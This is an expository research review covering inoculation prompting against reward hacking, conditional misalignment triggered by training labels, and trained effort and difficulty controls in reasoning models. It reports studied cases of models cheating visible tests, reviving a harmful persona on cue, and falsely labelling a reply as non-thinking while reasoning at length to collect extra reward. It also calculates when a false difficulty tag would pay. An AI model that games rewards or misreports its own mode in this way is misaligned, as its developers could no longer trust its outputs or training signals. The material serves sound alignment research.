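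In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on programming solutions that passed a visible test by returning its expected value but failed other tests. During training, the instruction asked for code that would pass only the given test. When later prompted without that instruction, the model wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained on the same data with ordinary prompts. With two of the four training instructions they tried, it solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a cheat. The researchers think it learnt Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

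Similar benefits appeared in three other settings: restaurant reviews with a misleading correlation, flattery in mathematics, and hostile replies on Reddit. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The wording could matter a great deal. On the mathematics task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way.

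Korbak and colleagues' conditional training needs a good or bad label for each piece of text, whereas inoculation needs only an instruction describing the fault. To write that instruction, the developer has to know about the fault in advance. The inoculation experiments therefore support the claim that a developer can make much of a known exploit depend on a label, but they don't test whether asking for a high rating avoids exploits that nobody has noticed. Even the claim about known exploits relies on generalisation, because every training prompt contains the instruction and ordinary prompts leave it out.

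### Why inoculation works

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. Their explanation is that the prompt had already made Spanish unsurprising, so training did little to change which language the model generally used.

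A member of the project gives a somewhat different account in the discussion of the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, which is that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen its tendency to cheat. Both accounts require the instruction to affect the model before training begins. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the instruction often had no such effect in experiments on harmful advice, possibly because the original models refused harmful requests.

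Some of the effect may not depend on what the instruction says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed prompt used during training can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so that removing it weakens the wanted behaviour as well as the unwanted one. But the meaning also matters. In Wichers and colleagues' programming task, unrelated instructions worked much worse than instructions to cheat. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong instructions reduced broadly harmful answers in three models from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, and that instructions naming the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts.

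Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models used a loophole in the answer checker on nearly every attempt while the instruction was present, and almost never after it was removed. On the coding tasks in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated on 23 to 45 per cent of attempts, depending on the test prompt. Without any protection, the rate under the training prompt was 49.8 per cent. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore uses it alongside reward maximisation, which the 2022 proposal was meant to replace.

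Inoculation may also suppress a fault without teaching the right behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* revisits the mathematics task, using a version designed to prevent shortcuts. The trained models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the correct answer.

### What happens when the label returns

A label used in training to control an exploit can bring the exploit back when it appears in a prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The model then gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of responses to prompts in the format of those answers. Inoculation, which here meant adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, nearly always prevented this in most runs when the test had no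 system prompt. Restoring the instruction in the test raised the rate to almost 100 per cent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in some runs.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why some prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly than others. Prompts had a stronger effect when they put the network into an internal state similar to its state in training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, although the evidence is a correlation in one family of models.

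Training a model on its own outputs helps to some extent. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learnt to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When it wrote those answers itself, the similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered harmful behaviour on other questions. The exact training instruction still triggered it in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model wrote the training data.

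Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address the missing comparison in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They take a small set of examples known to be free of the bad behaviour, pair them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculate the rest. The clean examples make up 5 per cent of the data but are repeated to fill a quarter of the training positions. Across six combinations of models and traits, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts and, on average, preserved more of the wanted behaviour than plain inoculation. Mislabelling bad examples as clean did considerable harm, but mistakenly putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little.

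The inoculation prompt could still elicit the unwanted behaviour, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues also replaced some of the bad responses under that prompt with clean ones. The behaviour under the prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of bad responses replaced, as the identity for conditioned models would predict. Replacing half of them removed about half of the behaviour. A user who knew the prompt could still elicit the remaining behaviour.

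## Reasoning models given an effort level or a token budget

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer reasoning models with an effort setting. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the system writes the chosen value into the prompt for the company's Claude models, so the setting there is literally a conditioning label. Because the label specifies how much of a resource to use, a test has to measure both how much the model wrote and how good the answer was.

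### Training a model to follow a stated effort

Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, published a way to train such a setting. They add a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort" to the end of each mathematics question and use reinforcement learning to give the sentence its meaning. For each question, the program draws an effort level r at random between 0.2 and 1, and the model writes 16 reasoning traces. The program picks out the traces that reach the correct answer and sets a limit of

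2.5 × r × (average length of the correct traces).

A trace gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and shorter than the limit, and 0 otherwise. Training then favours traces with rewards above the group's average.

If the correct traces average 2,000 tokens, the limit is 5,000 tokens at 100 per cent effort, 2,000 at 40 per cent and 1,000 at 20 per cent. Only settings below 40 per cent put the limit below the average. The average comes from traces written under the same effort sentence, so the limit falls as those traces get shorter. Requiring correct answers counteracts this, because a trace too short to solve the problem earns no reward.

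Unlike hindsight labelling, this rule gives a wrong trace no credit for having the requested length. It also doesn't reward padding, because it sets only an upper limit on length. Traces can still get longer at higher settings because longer ones are more often correct, and a higher limit allows them to be rewarded.

Hard questions remain a problem at low settings. If none of the 16 traces is correct, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If exactly one is correct, its length is the average for correct traces, so it passes only when r is above 0.4.

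### A relative limit against a fixed price

A more obvious rule would charge for every token:

reward = correctness − λ × (number of tokens),

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ is the price. Kleinman and colleagues agree that this is the right way to judge a finished model, since users pay for tokens and waiting time. Their objection is to using it for training. Here is an invented example with a price of 0.0001 per token:

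| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a correct trace | 500 | 12,000 |
| Reward for a correct trace of that length | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| Reward for a correct trace half as long | 0.975 | 0.40 |
| Length limit at 20 per cent effort | 250 | 6,000 |

On the hard question, an immediate wrong guess gets a reward of about zero, which is higher than the reward for a correct solution of the usual length. The model therefore learns to give up unless it happens to find a solution in under 10,000 tokens. On the easy question, halving the trace adds only 0.025 to the reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer. A fixed cap of 2,000 tokens would give the model no training signal about length on either question, because every ordinary trace would be under the cap on the easy question and over it on the hard one. The relative limit requires the same proportional saving on both.

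Kleinman and colleagues tested this with a different label. The prompt told a small model that a question was worth between 1 and 5 points, and more points allowed longer traces. With the relative limit, the model wrote more and answered more accurately as the points increased. They then replaced the limit with a penalty per token, divided by the number of points. With a penalty of 0.0001, the traces got shorter but didn't vary with the points. With a penalty of 0.001, they did vary with the points, but only within a narrow range. They also stayed below 2,000 tokens on every dataset, and accuracy was much lower. This is expected from the formula, because at 1,000 tokens the penalty cancels the whole reward for a correct answer to a one-point question.

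The label in this test showed only what an answer was worth, but the model learnt to treat it as an effort setting because the reward linked that worth to effort.

### The threefold shortening and its conditions

The main experiments used four Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which already wrote long reasoning traces because their developers had trained them on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Kleinman and colleagues trained them further on about 40,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of test problems, the traces shrank to roughly a third of their original length, while accuracy stayed the same or rose. The shortened traces were also about a third as long as those of a model given ordinary reinforcement learning.

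The result holds for mathematics at fairly high settings. During training, accuracy rose only at effort levels above 70 per cent. On questions from a law school admission test, the model did better after training than before, and used fewer tokens. But it lost accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where it fell below both the original model and the one with ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising the effort level still produced longer and more accurate answers on all three tests.

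At the start of training, the effort sentence made almost no difference to length or accuracy. The models had to learn what it meant, and even then 50 per cent effort did not mean half as many tokens. On a problem about bags of coins, the trained model wrote 1,183 tokens at 100 per cent effort and 224 at 50 per cent, and was right both times. On a harder problem about colouring an octagon, it wrote 3,503 tokens at 50 per cent, including the words "I'm not sure", and got the answer wrong.

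A developer can correct the scale afterwards. Kleinman and colleagues measured trace lengths on 45 problems and used them to convert a requested percentage into the value of r that produced it. On new problems, the number of tokens differed from the requested share by about 11 per cent on average. A similar conversion for accuracy had an error of about 4 per cent.

Other methods let the user state a number of tokens. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to match a stated length or stay under it. s1 leaves the model unchanged and uses a program that ends the reasoning at the stated number, or adds the word "Wait" if the model starts to stop too early. Either way, the user has to guess how much reasoning the question needs. In a comparison of models with 1.5 billion parameters, the relative method was more accurate for a given number of tokens than the version of L1 that matches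 an exact length. It was slightly better than the version that sets a maximum, but only at effort levels above 60 per cent. At full effort, the relative method spent only about 20 per cent of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems.

A relative setting should also carry over better from one kind of task to another. Kleinman and colleagues set a penalty for time based on how long people get per problem in real examinations: 12 minutes in AIME, the hardest set, 3 minutes in AMC, and an assumed 1 minute in MATH500. The number of tokens that best balanced errors against the time penalty differed greatly between the three sets, but the best effort level was about the same.

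### Comparing answers at the same length

When a model gives a correct answer after a short reasoning trace, it may have reasoned more efficiently or only stopped sooner. To distinguish these, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, ran a model on the same question under two conditions and compared the answers after the same number of reasoning tokens. If a run had already finished by that point, they used its answer. Otherwise, they ended the reasoning there and took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. They used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

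The researchers gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. This shortened the typical trace by 12 to 17 per cent, but the size of the limit had little effect. When the limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond went from 3,740.5 tokens to 3,925, and on MMLU-Pro it stayed between 881 and 929. For individual questions, this 32-fold increase lengthened the trace by about 4 to 6 per cent (roughly a power law with an exponent of 0.012 or 0.018).

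A simple compliance rate would have hidden this. On GPQA Diamond, only 1.9 per cent of traces stayed within the tightest limit, while 99.2 per cent stayed within the loosest, 16,384 tokens. The model would have written less than that on most questions anyway, so the second figure doesn't show that it was following the limit.

The model did represent the number internally at the end of the prompt, where Carlon and colleagues could recover it with an accuracy of 0.94 on GPQA Diamond and 0.91 on MMLU-Pro. Once the reasoning began, the accuracy mostly fell to chance. Similarly, the effort sentence in the prompt had almost no effect on Kleinman and colleagues' models before training.

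The prompt also did not reliably improve the answers available at a given length. On GPQA Diamond, the differences ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, they were +2.0, +0.7, −0.9 and +0.1 points at the four lengths tested, and only the gain at 512 tokens was clearly above zero.

Asking the model to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early, without giving a number, worked better. On MMLU-Pro, this instruction raised accuracy after 512 tokens of reasoning from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent. It also shortened the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679. Part of the accuracy gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs of runs in which neither had finished, so the instruction also changed the reasoning itself. After 2,048 tokens, the gain was 1 point and could have been due to chance. In the same experiment, making the stated number match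 the actual cut-off changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

### What low effort gains by finishing first

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released openly in two sizes, were trained with low, medium and high effort settings. Carlon and colleagues let a low- or medium-effort run finish, then cut off the high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The lower setting scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher in all eight comparisons.

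This comparison favours the lower setting, because it cuts off the high-effort run at the point where the low-effort run stopped. Suppose a low-effort run compares two options, chooses one and stops after 600 tokens. The high-effort run is still checking the second option at that point, so low effort wins the comparison, even though the high-effort run would have reached the same answer after 3,000 tokens.

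To see how much of the advantage came from this, Carlon and colleagues compared all runs at a fixed 512 tokens. The lower settings were now ahead by 2.8 to 19.0 points. The largest positive contribution in every comparison, 3.4 to 15.8 points, came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points. The lower settings therefore reached an answer sooner, but there was little sign that their unfinished reasoning was better.

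A model can still be more accurate at high effort if it is allowed to finish, so a higher setting may help a user who can wait. A user who needs an answer within 512 tokens is better off with a lower one.

After completing a lower-effort run, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 on 21 to 36 per cent of questions, compared with 0.2 to 12 per cent when a high-effort run was interrupted. A model that has finished with the wrong answer is often almost certain of it. Accuracy doesn't measure this risk, but it matters if another program uses the model's confidence to decide when to ask for help.

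### A ceiling or a dial

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reach a different view of the same two gpt-oss models. They gave the models six kinds of short problem, including sums, syllogisms and judgements about causes, and compared the average trace length at high and low effort. The setting changed almost nothing on arithmetic, where the ratio was about 1.0. It had a larger effect on logic and relational problems, which already had longer traces, but this effect was small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on reasoning, while training has already fixed how much the model writes for each problem.

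Both groups used gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the models can't explain the disagreement. The tasks probably explain much of it. A ceiling on length would leave short traces unchanged, but they would also stay unchanged if a sum took so few steps that low effort had nothing to remove. The graduate science questions leave far more room for low effort to shorten the reasoning. In Carlon and colleagues' tests at 512 tokens, the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not in 13.5 to 73.7 per cent of pairs. A setting that barely changed length could not produce the higher figures.

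The measures differ too. Hu and Wang mainly wanted to know whether trace length follows the time that people need for the same problems. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at every effort setting, and the correlations within tasks were nearly constant. But they correlated the logarithms of the two quantities, so the results would have been the same if high effort had tripled the length of every trace. The stable correlations show that the setting preserves the relative lengths of traces, which is compatible with either a ceiling or a dial. Only the direct comparison of lengths supports the ceiling, and it makes the effect of the setting look small by comparing it with the gap between addition and causal judgement.

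Carlon and colleagues could classify the effort setting of a gpt-oss run from its first 64 tokens with an accuracy of 0.70. A ceiling that matters only when the model approaches it shouldn't affect the opening words. The setting therefore seems to influence the style of reasoning from the start, even if most of its measurable benefit at 512 tokens comes from stopping sooner.

Kleinman and colleagues' method also shows that one model can fit both descriptions. Their reward is a ceiling, because it penalises only traces that exceed the limit, but the trained model behaves as if it had a dial, with length and accuracy rising steadily as the stated effort increases. The ceiling moves with each question's usual length, so it applies to easy questions as well as hard ones.

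### When effort changes whether the model reasons at all

In some models, a low effort setting can remove the reasoning trace. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked Claude Opus 5 to answer each of 18 workplace dilemmas with a single letter. They ran each dilemma 40 times at every effort level and counted the calls in which the model used any reasoning tokens.

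| Effort | Calls with reasoning, of 720 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 0 | 0% |
| High | 24 | 3.3% |
| Extra high | 81 | 11.2% |
| Maximum | 157 | 21.8% |

The setting clearly had an effect, but even at the maximum the model answered without reasoning in nearly four-fifths of the calls. Its choices hardly changed across the five levels. On a scale from 0 (an even split between the two options) to 1 (the same choice every time), the average stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether more effort would have improved accuracy.

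These counts measure how often the model reasoned, and Won and colleagues caution that they don't establish whether it reasoned for longer each time. Average trace length across all calls combines the two. If a model reasons for 1,000 tokens in 10 per cent of calls at one setting and in 20 per cent at another, the average doubles from 100 to 200 tokens although no individual trace has grown. The average alone therefore can't distinguish a setting that makes the model reason more often from one that lengthens every trace.

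The share also depends heavily on the setup. In another batch, again at maximum effort, Opus 5 reasoned in 492 of 720 calls, or 68.3 per cent. The prompts were in Korean instead of English, and the researchers had explicitly switched on the mode in which the model chooses when to reason, instead of relying on the default. They don't know which change mattered. Under the same conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in 98.8 per cent of calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 17.6 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the count ranged from 32 of 40 calls on one dilemma to none on nine others.

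The three sets of results therefore differ for more than one reason. Hu and Wang used short problems, which leave the gpt-oss models little reasoning to cut, and a uniform change in length would not affect their correlations. The Opus 5 experiment used a different model, type of question and measure, so its results don't establish which of these made reasoning so rare. No study has yet run both model families on the same easy and hard questions and recorded how often they reason, how long each trace is, and how accurate the answers are.

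### What the settings promise in late 2026

Developers describe their settings as guidance. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It lists five levels, from low to max, although some models support fewer. Most Claude models default to high, while Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The setting covers everything the model writes, including its calls to external tools, so lower effort also means fewer and shorter tool calls.

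OpenAI lists up to seven effort values, from "none" to "max", and the choice and default depend on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects requests with effort set to "none". At any setting, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its setting as a control on the maximum depth of thinking, but calls the levels relative guidelines and doesn't guarantee a number of tokens. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* says that Claude adjusts its work to the problem and that effort moves that baseline up or down.

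The descriptions don't always match measured behaviour. *Steering thinking* says that Claude always thinks at the maximum setting and almost always at high. In Won and colleagues' English test, Opus 5 thought in 21.8 per cent of calls at maximum and 3.3 per cent at high. However, the test used an unusual prompt, a request for one letter, and *Steering thinking* offers general guidance for several models.

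The same effort label can also stand for different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic says it calibrated Sonnet 5.5's levels differently from Sonnet 5's, and recommends retesting the levels on each new model. In June 2026, its *Effort* page noted that Opus 4.7 followed the setting more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium. SteerLM's users had a similar problem, because the best verbosity score changed with the training data.

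Anthropic's older Claude models let developers set a budget of thinking tokens, but Opus 4.7 replaces the budget with effort levels. Developers no longer have to guess how many tokens a question requires, but their bill is less predictable. On Google's developer forum, a user in the thread *thinkingLevel* listed nine calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the low setting. Seven used between 100 and 3,188 thinking tokens, and two used about 62,900, although the user described the tasks as equally complex. Nobody has independently verified these figures, but if they are accurate, the low setting did not set a firm upper limit on thinking tokens.

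Anthropic and OpenAI separately let users cap the total number of output tokens, including reasoning. The program stops the model when it reaches the cap, which may be before any of the answer appears. OpenAI warns that users still pay for the reasoning in that case, and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Carlon and colleagues' results suggest that combining high effort with a tight cap is a particularly poor choice. Their interrupted high-effort runs did much worse than completed low-effort ones, even though the program forced an answer from every interrupted run.

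## Models that label a problem easy or hard before solving it

A user who chooses an effort setting has to guess how much reasoning a question needs. In *AdaCtrl*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make that guess themselves. The model begins each reply with its own estimate of the difficulty, the tag "Easy" or "Hard", and then reasons briefly or at length. The tag also works as a conditioning label, because the model predicts every later word from text that includes it. A user can therefore write the tag instead, and the model continues from there.

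The paper's example is evaluating log₂(64), which is 6. When the user supplied the tag "Hard", the model wrote 1,144 tokens. It found the answer, checked it, tried other methods and remarked that it might be overcomplicating things. Two replies tagged "Easy" took 252 and 386 tokens. The user supplied the tag for one of them, and the model chose it for the other. All three replies gave the right answer.

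### How AdaCtrl trains the tag

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on problems from DeepMath, which rates problems from 1 to 9 for difficulty. Huang and colleagues counted problems rated 5 or lower as easy. They used the model they planned to train, Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters, to write short solutions to the easy problems, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write long solutions to the hard ones. They discarded the wrong solutions, put the matching easy or hard tag in front of each remaining one, and trained on 4,000 of each kind.

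This stage mostly teaches the format. Afterward, the smaller model still tagged more than three-quarters of the problems in AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, as easy.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on another 30,000 problems. The model writes 16 replies to each one, and the program counts the problem as easy if more than 10 are correct. "Hard" therefore means hard for this model at this point in its training, whatever the dataset's rating. Each reply then earns

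reward = outcome + α × tag + β × length,

with α and β both set to 0.5. The three terms are:

- **Outcome:** 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
- **Tag:** 1 if the tag agrees with the success count, 0 if it disagrees, and −1 if the reply has no tag.
- **Length:** (1 + cos(πl/L))/2 if the tag is "Easy", where l is the length of the reply and L is the length of the longest of the 16. It is 0 if the tag is "Hard".

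The length term falls from nearly 1 for a very short reply to 0 for the longest. Training then reinforces replies whose total is above the group's average.

Labels based on sixteen attempts are noisy for borderline problems. If the model solves a problem 60 per cent of the time, the program will still label it easy in about a third of groups of sixteen.

### Accuracy, length and the quality of the tags

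The table shows accuracy in per cent for the smaller model, with the average number of tokens in brackets. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH500 mixes easy and hard problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.3 (1,806) | 73.0 (629) | 91.6 (273) |
| Long solutions, then reward for correctness | 21.3 (18,779) | 66.8 (8,422) | 88.9 (3,897) |
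| Short and long solutions, then reward for correctness | 18.3 (16,912) | 73.0 (3,798) | 90.7 (370) |
| AdaCtrl | 21.3 (16,890) | 74.0 (3,196) | 91.0 (349) |

Huang and colleagues emphasise a 91 per cent reduction in length on GSM8K, which compares the last row with the second. Nearly all of it comes from including short solutions in the first stage, since the model in the third row already used only 370 tokens. The starting model used even fewer and was slightly more accurate. AdaCtrl's achievement is to keep most of that brevity on easy problems while almost doubling accuracy on AIME.

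The tag and length rewards contributed more on harder problems. Compared with the third row, they shortened MATH500 replies by 16 per cent and raised AIME accuracy by about 3 points. With the larger model, they raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 27.5 to 34.6 per cent. The AIME figures are averages of eight runs on only 30 problems, so a difference of 3 points equals about one problem. On MATH500, average reply length rose steadily with the official difficulty rating, from 363 tokens at level 1 to 6,257 at level 5.

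Huang and colleagues also checked the tags against fresh success counts. The smaller model's tags were right for 93 to 95 per cent of AIME problems, 88 per cent of MATH500 and 97 per cent of GSM8K. The model tagged 99.85 per cent of GSM8K problems as easy, so always writing "Easy" would have scored practically the same. On AIME, it wrote "Hard" at least 98 per cent of the time, so always writing "Hard" would have come within two points. MATH500 is the better test because it mixes easy and hard problems. The model solves 74 per cent of them, so always writing "Easy" would probably be right about three-quarters of the time. The model's 88 per cent is clearly better, though it still mislabels about 60 of the 500 problems.

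### Difficulty statements inside the training data

In *Think How to Think*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) taught a similar habit by fine-tuning alone, using a method they call TH2T. They first asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to rate the difficulty of problems. Its ratings matched the intended category only 10 to 20 per cent of the time, partly because it usually chose medium when the choices were easy, medium and hard.

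Reply lengths offer some independent support. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) compared pairs of models and predicted that each would write more on questions both found hard than on questions only the other found hard. In some cases, the average reply was shorter on the questions both found hard.

The first stage of TH2T labels difficulty with a sentence, where AdaCtrl uses a tag. Easy problems come from GSM8K, with short solutions that are written by an ordinary language model and begin "This is a simple question, let's think quickly." Hard problems come from the upper levels of MATH, with long solutions that are written by the reasoning model and begin "It seems difficult, let's think thoroughly." The researchers call these opening sentences difficulty hypnosis. The model learns to write them itself, and they then steer the rest of its reply.

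The second stage edits some of the long solutions. GPT-4 looks for unnecessary checks and detours. The program cuts the solution off at that point and inserts "Everything seems ok, let's move on." Endless loops were too rare in the training data, so the researchers created some by repeating a passage three times and then adding a sentence in which the model identifies the loop and breaks out of it. The finished dataset contains 8,000 examples.

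In the prompt-only baseline, the original model was told to think quickly if it found the problem easy and to take its time otherwise. The table again gives accuracy, with token counts in brackets.

| Version, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5 (1,057) | 85.2 (2,857) | 50.0 (10,570) |
| Prompt only | 90.6 (906) | 86.0 (2,726) | 46.7 (10,209) |
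| TH2T | 92.9 (275) | 86.8 (1,772) | 50.0 (7,490) |
| TH2T without difficulty statements | 90.8 (503) | 85.2 (1,906) | 50.0 (8,213) |
| TH2T without the second stage's statements | 92.0 (397) | 86.0 (2,265) | 46.7 (8,684) |

The prompt shortened replies by 3 to 14 per cent, but with a 14-billion-parameter model it made them slightly longer on two of the three tests. When Huang and colleagues asked the larger Qwen model to state the difficulty first, without training it to do so, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.9 to 85.8 per cent. Asking a model to judge difficulty is apparently of little use until it has been trained to solve problems differently depending on that judgement.

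But TH2T also trained on short solutions, which would shorten replies even without difficulty statements. The fourth row is better evidence of the statements' own effect. Without them, GSM8K replies were almost twice as long and accuracy was 2 points lower, while results on MATH-500 changed little. The second stage mattered more on MATH-500, where the complete method reduced the share of wrong answers that ended in a loop from 59.5 to 21.4 per cent.

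After training, the model's difficulty ratings were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Every easy training example came from GSM8K, so the model might have learnt only to recognise which collection a problem came from. On Omni-MATH, an olympiad collection absent from the training data, it still rated 29 of 30 low-level problems as easy and 28 of 30 higher-level ones as hard. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the judgement carries over to new collections.

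### Choosing whether to think, with no difficulty tag

A model can also choose how much to reason without labeling the problem's difficulty. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, trained models to begin with a control token that selects one of two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and in no-thinking mode it leaves the trace empty. The first stage of training uses about 600,000 examples of each mode. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model when to use each mode.

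Adding a bonus to the reward for correct replies in no-thinking mode can cause the model to stop thinking altogether. For example, if a group of eight replies contains five short correct ones that earn 1.5, two long correct ones that earn 1, and one wrong one that earns 0, the average is 1.19, so training makes the long correct replies less probable. Xu and colleagues instead compare replies on correctness alone, then add the bonus only to the short correct ones. In the example, this lowers the average to 0.875, so the long correct replies are above it.

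The control token is a single token in a reply that may contain 20,000, so its share of the training signal is tiny. With the token at its ordinary weight, the balance between the two modes hardly changed during training. Multiplying that weight by ten let the model learn to choose between them.

The trained model with 7 billion parameters skipped the reasoning trace on 77.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems but on only 12.5 per cent of AIME 2024 problems. It scored 69.2 per cent on AIME using 17,762 tokens, while a version that always thinks scored 65.6 per cent using 29,936. AdaCtrl's smaller model split the problems similarly, tagging 76 per cent of MATH-500 as easy and almost none of AIME. A model can therefore make this kind of adjustment without a difficulty tag.

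In *DeepCompress* (2025), the training program labels a question "Simple" if the model solves it more often than the average question in the batch, and "Hard" if less often. The label changes only the length reward, and the model never writes it in its reply.

A developer can check an explicit tag such as "Hard" against the model's success rate, whereas a decision to skip the trace is harder to call right or wrong. The tag also gives the user a simple control, although a mode token can do that too. How well such controls work may depend on training. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) cites studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning after an instruction to skip it, while fine-tuned models complied. It is still unclear whether the tag also improves accuracy, because none of these groups trained the same model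 with and without it under otherwise equal rewards, though TH2T's fourth row comes closest to that comparison.

### Whether a false tag could pay

A model rewarded for short replies to problems it labels easy might learn to label everything easy. It might also label easy problems hard to avoid having to be brief. Huang and colleagues did not test for either strategy directly, but the reward each would earn can be calculated from their published formula. The following calculations set both weights at 0.5 and assume that a short reply is a tenth as long as the longest in its group.

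| Problem counts as | Tag | Reply | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | Short | 1.99 | −0.01 |
| Easy | Easy | Longest | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Easy | Hard | Any length | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Hard | Easy | Short | 1.49 | −0.51 |
| Hard | Easy | Longest | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Hard | Hard | Any length | 1.50 | −0.50 |

A model never gains by labeling an easy problem hard. The "Easy" tag doesn't limit length, so the model can write a long solution under the correct tag and still score 0.5 more than it would under the wrong one.

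Calling a hard problem easy is a closer matter. The false tag gains up to 0.5 for brevity and gives up exactly 0.5 for accuracy of the tag. For the same text, the true tag is ahead by

α − β × (length term),

which can't be negative as long as α is at least as large as β. With a short reply the difference is only 0.01. The margin is thin because a wrong tag scores 0. If it scored −1, like a missing tag, the true tag would always be ahead by at least 0.5.

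The brevity reward also doesn't require a correct answer. On a problem the model can't solve, a quick wrong guess tagged "Easy" earns −0.51, and a long failed attempt tagged "Hard" earns −0.50. This small difference may still matter because the training algorithm divides the rewards by their spread within each group. If all 16 replies are wrong, a difference of 0.01 may be the only one left, and the algorithm magnifies it into a normal-sized push towards "Hard". But a quick guess tagged "Hard" also earns −0.50, so the reward gives the model no reason to work on a problem it never solves.

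On problems the model can sometimes solve, the outcome term has the most effect on the reward, since a correct answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one. The smaller model solved 14.6 per cent of AIME 2024 problems when forced to use the "Easy" tag and 21.7 per cent when forced to use "Hard". If every problem counts as hard and the longest reply has 24,000 tokens, the average reward is about −0.21 under "Easy" and −0.07 under "Hard", and most of that difference comes from accuracy.

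Doubling β to 1 reverses the order, with the same calculation giving 0.28 for the false "Easy" tag and still −0.07 for the true one. Yet the exploit did not appear when Huang and colleagues trained a model with these weights. Its AIME 2024 replies averaged 15,616 tokens, far above the 1,652 of the forced "Easy" mode, and its accuracy was 22.1 per cent. A likely reason is that longer reasoning helped more on the training problems than it does on AIME. At these weights, the true tag scores higher once long reasoning raises the success rate by about 25 percentage points.

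The researchers also trained a model without the tag reward, which removes the protection entirely. Its accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points on the four tests, with the largest drop on AIME 2024. Overuse of "Easy" would produce that pattern, but they report only accuracy for this version, so the cause is uncertain.

### A measured case of mislabelling

Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, found mislabelling in AutoThink, an earlier system that chooses between thinking and no-thinking modes. A correct reply earns 2 in no-thinking mode and 1 in thinking mode, while a wrong reply earns −1 and 0 respectively. The program identifies the mode from the first token of the reply, so the model can label its reply as no-thinking and then reason at length in the answer section. If reasoning solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, the correct label earns 0.9 on average and the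 false one earns 1.7.

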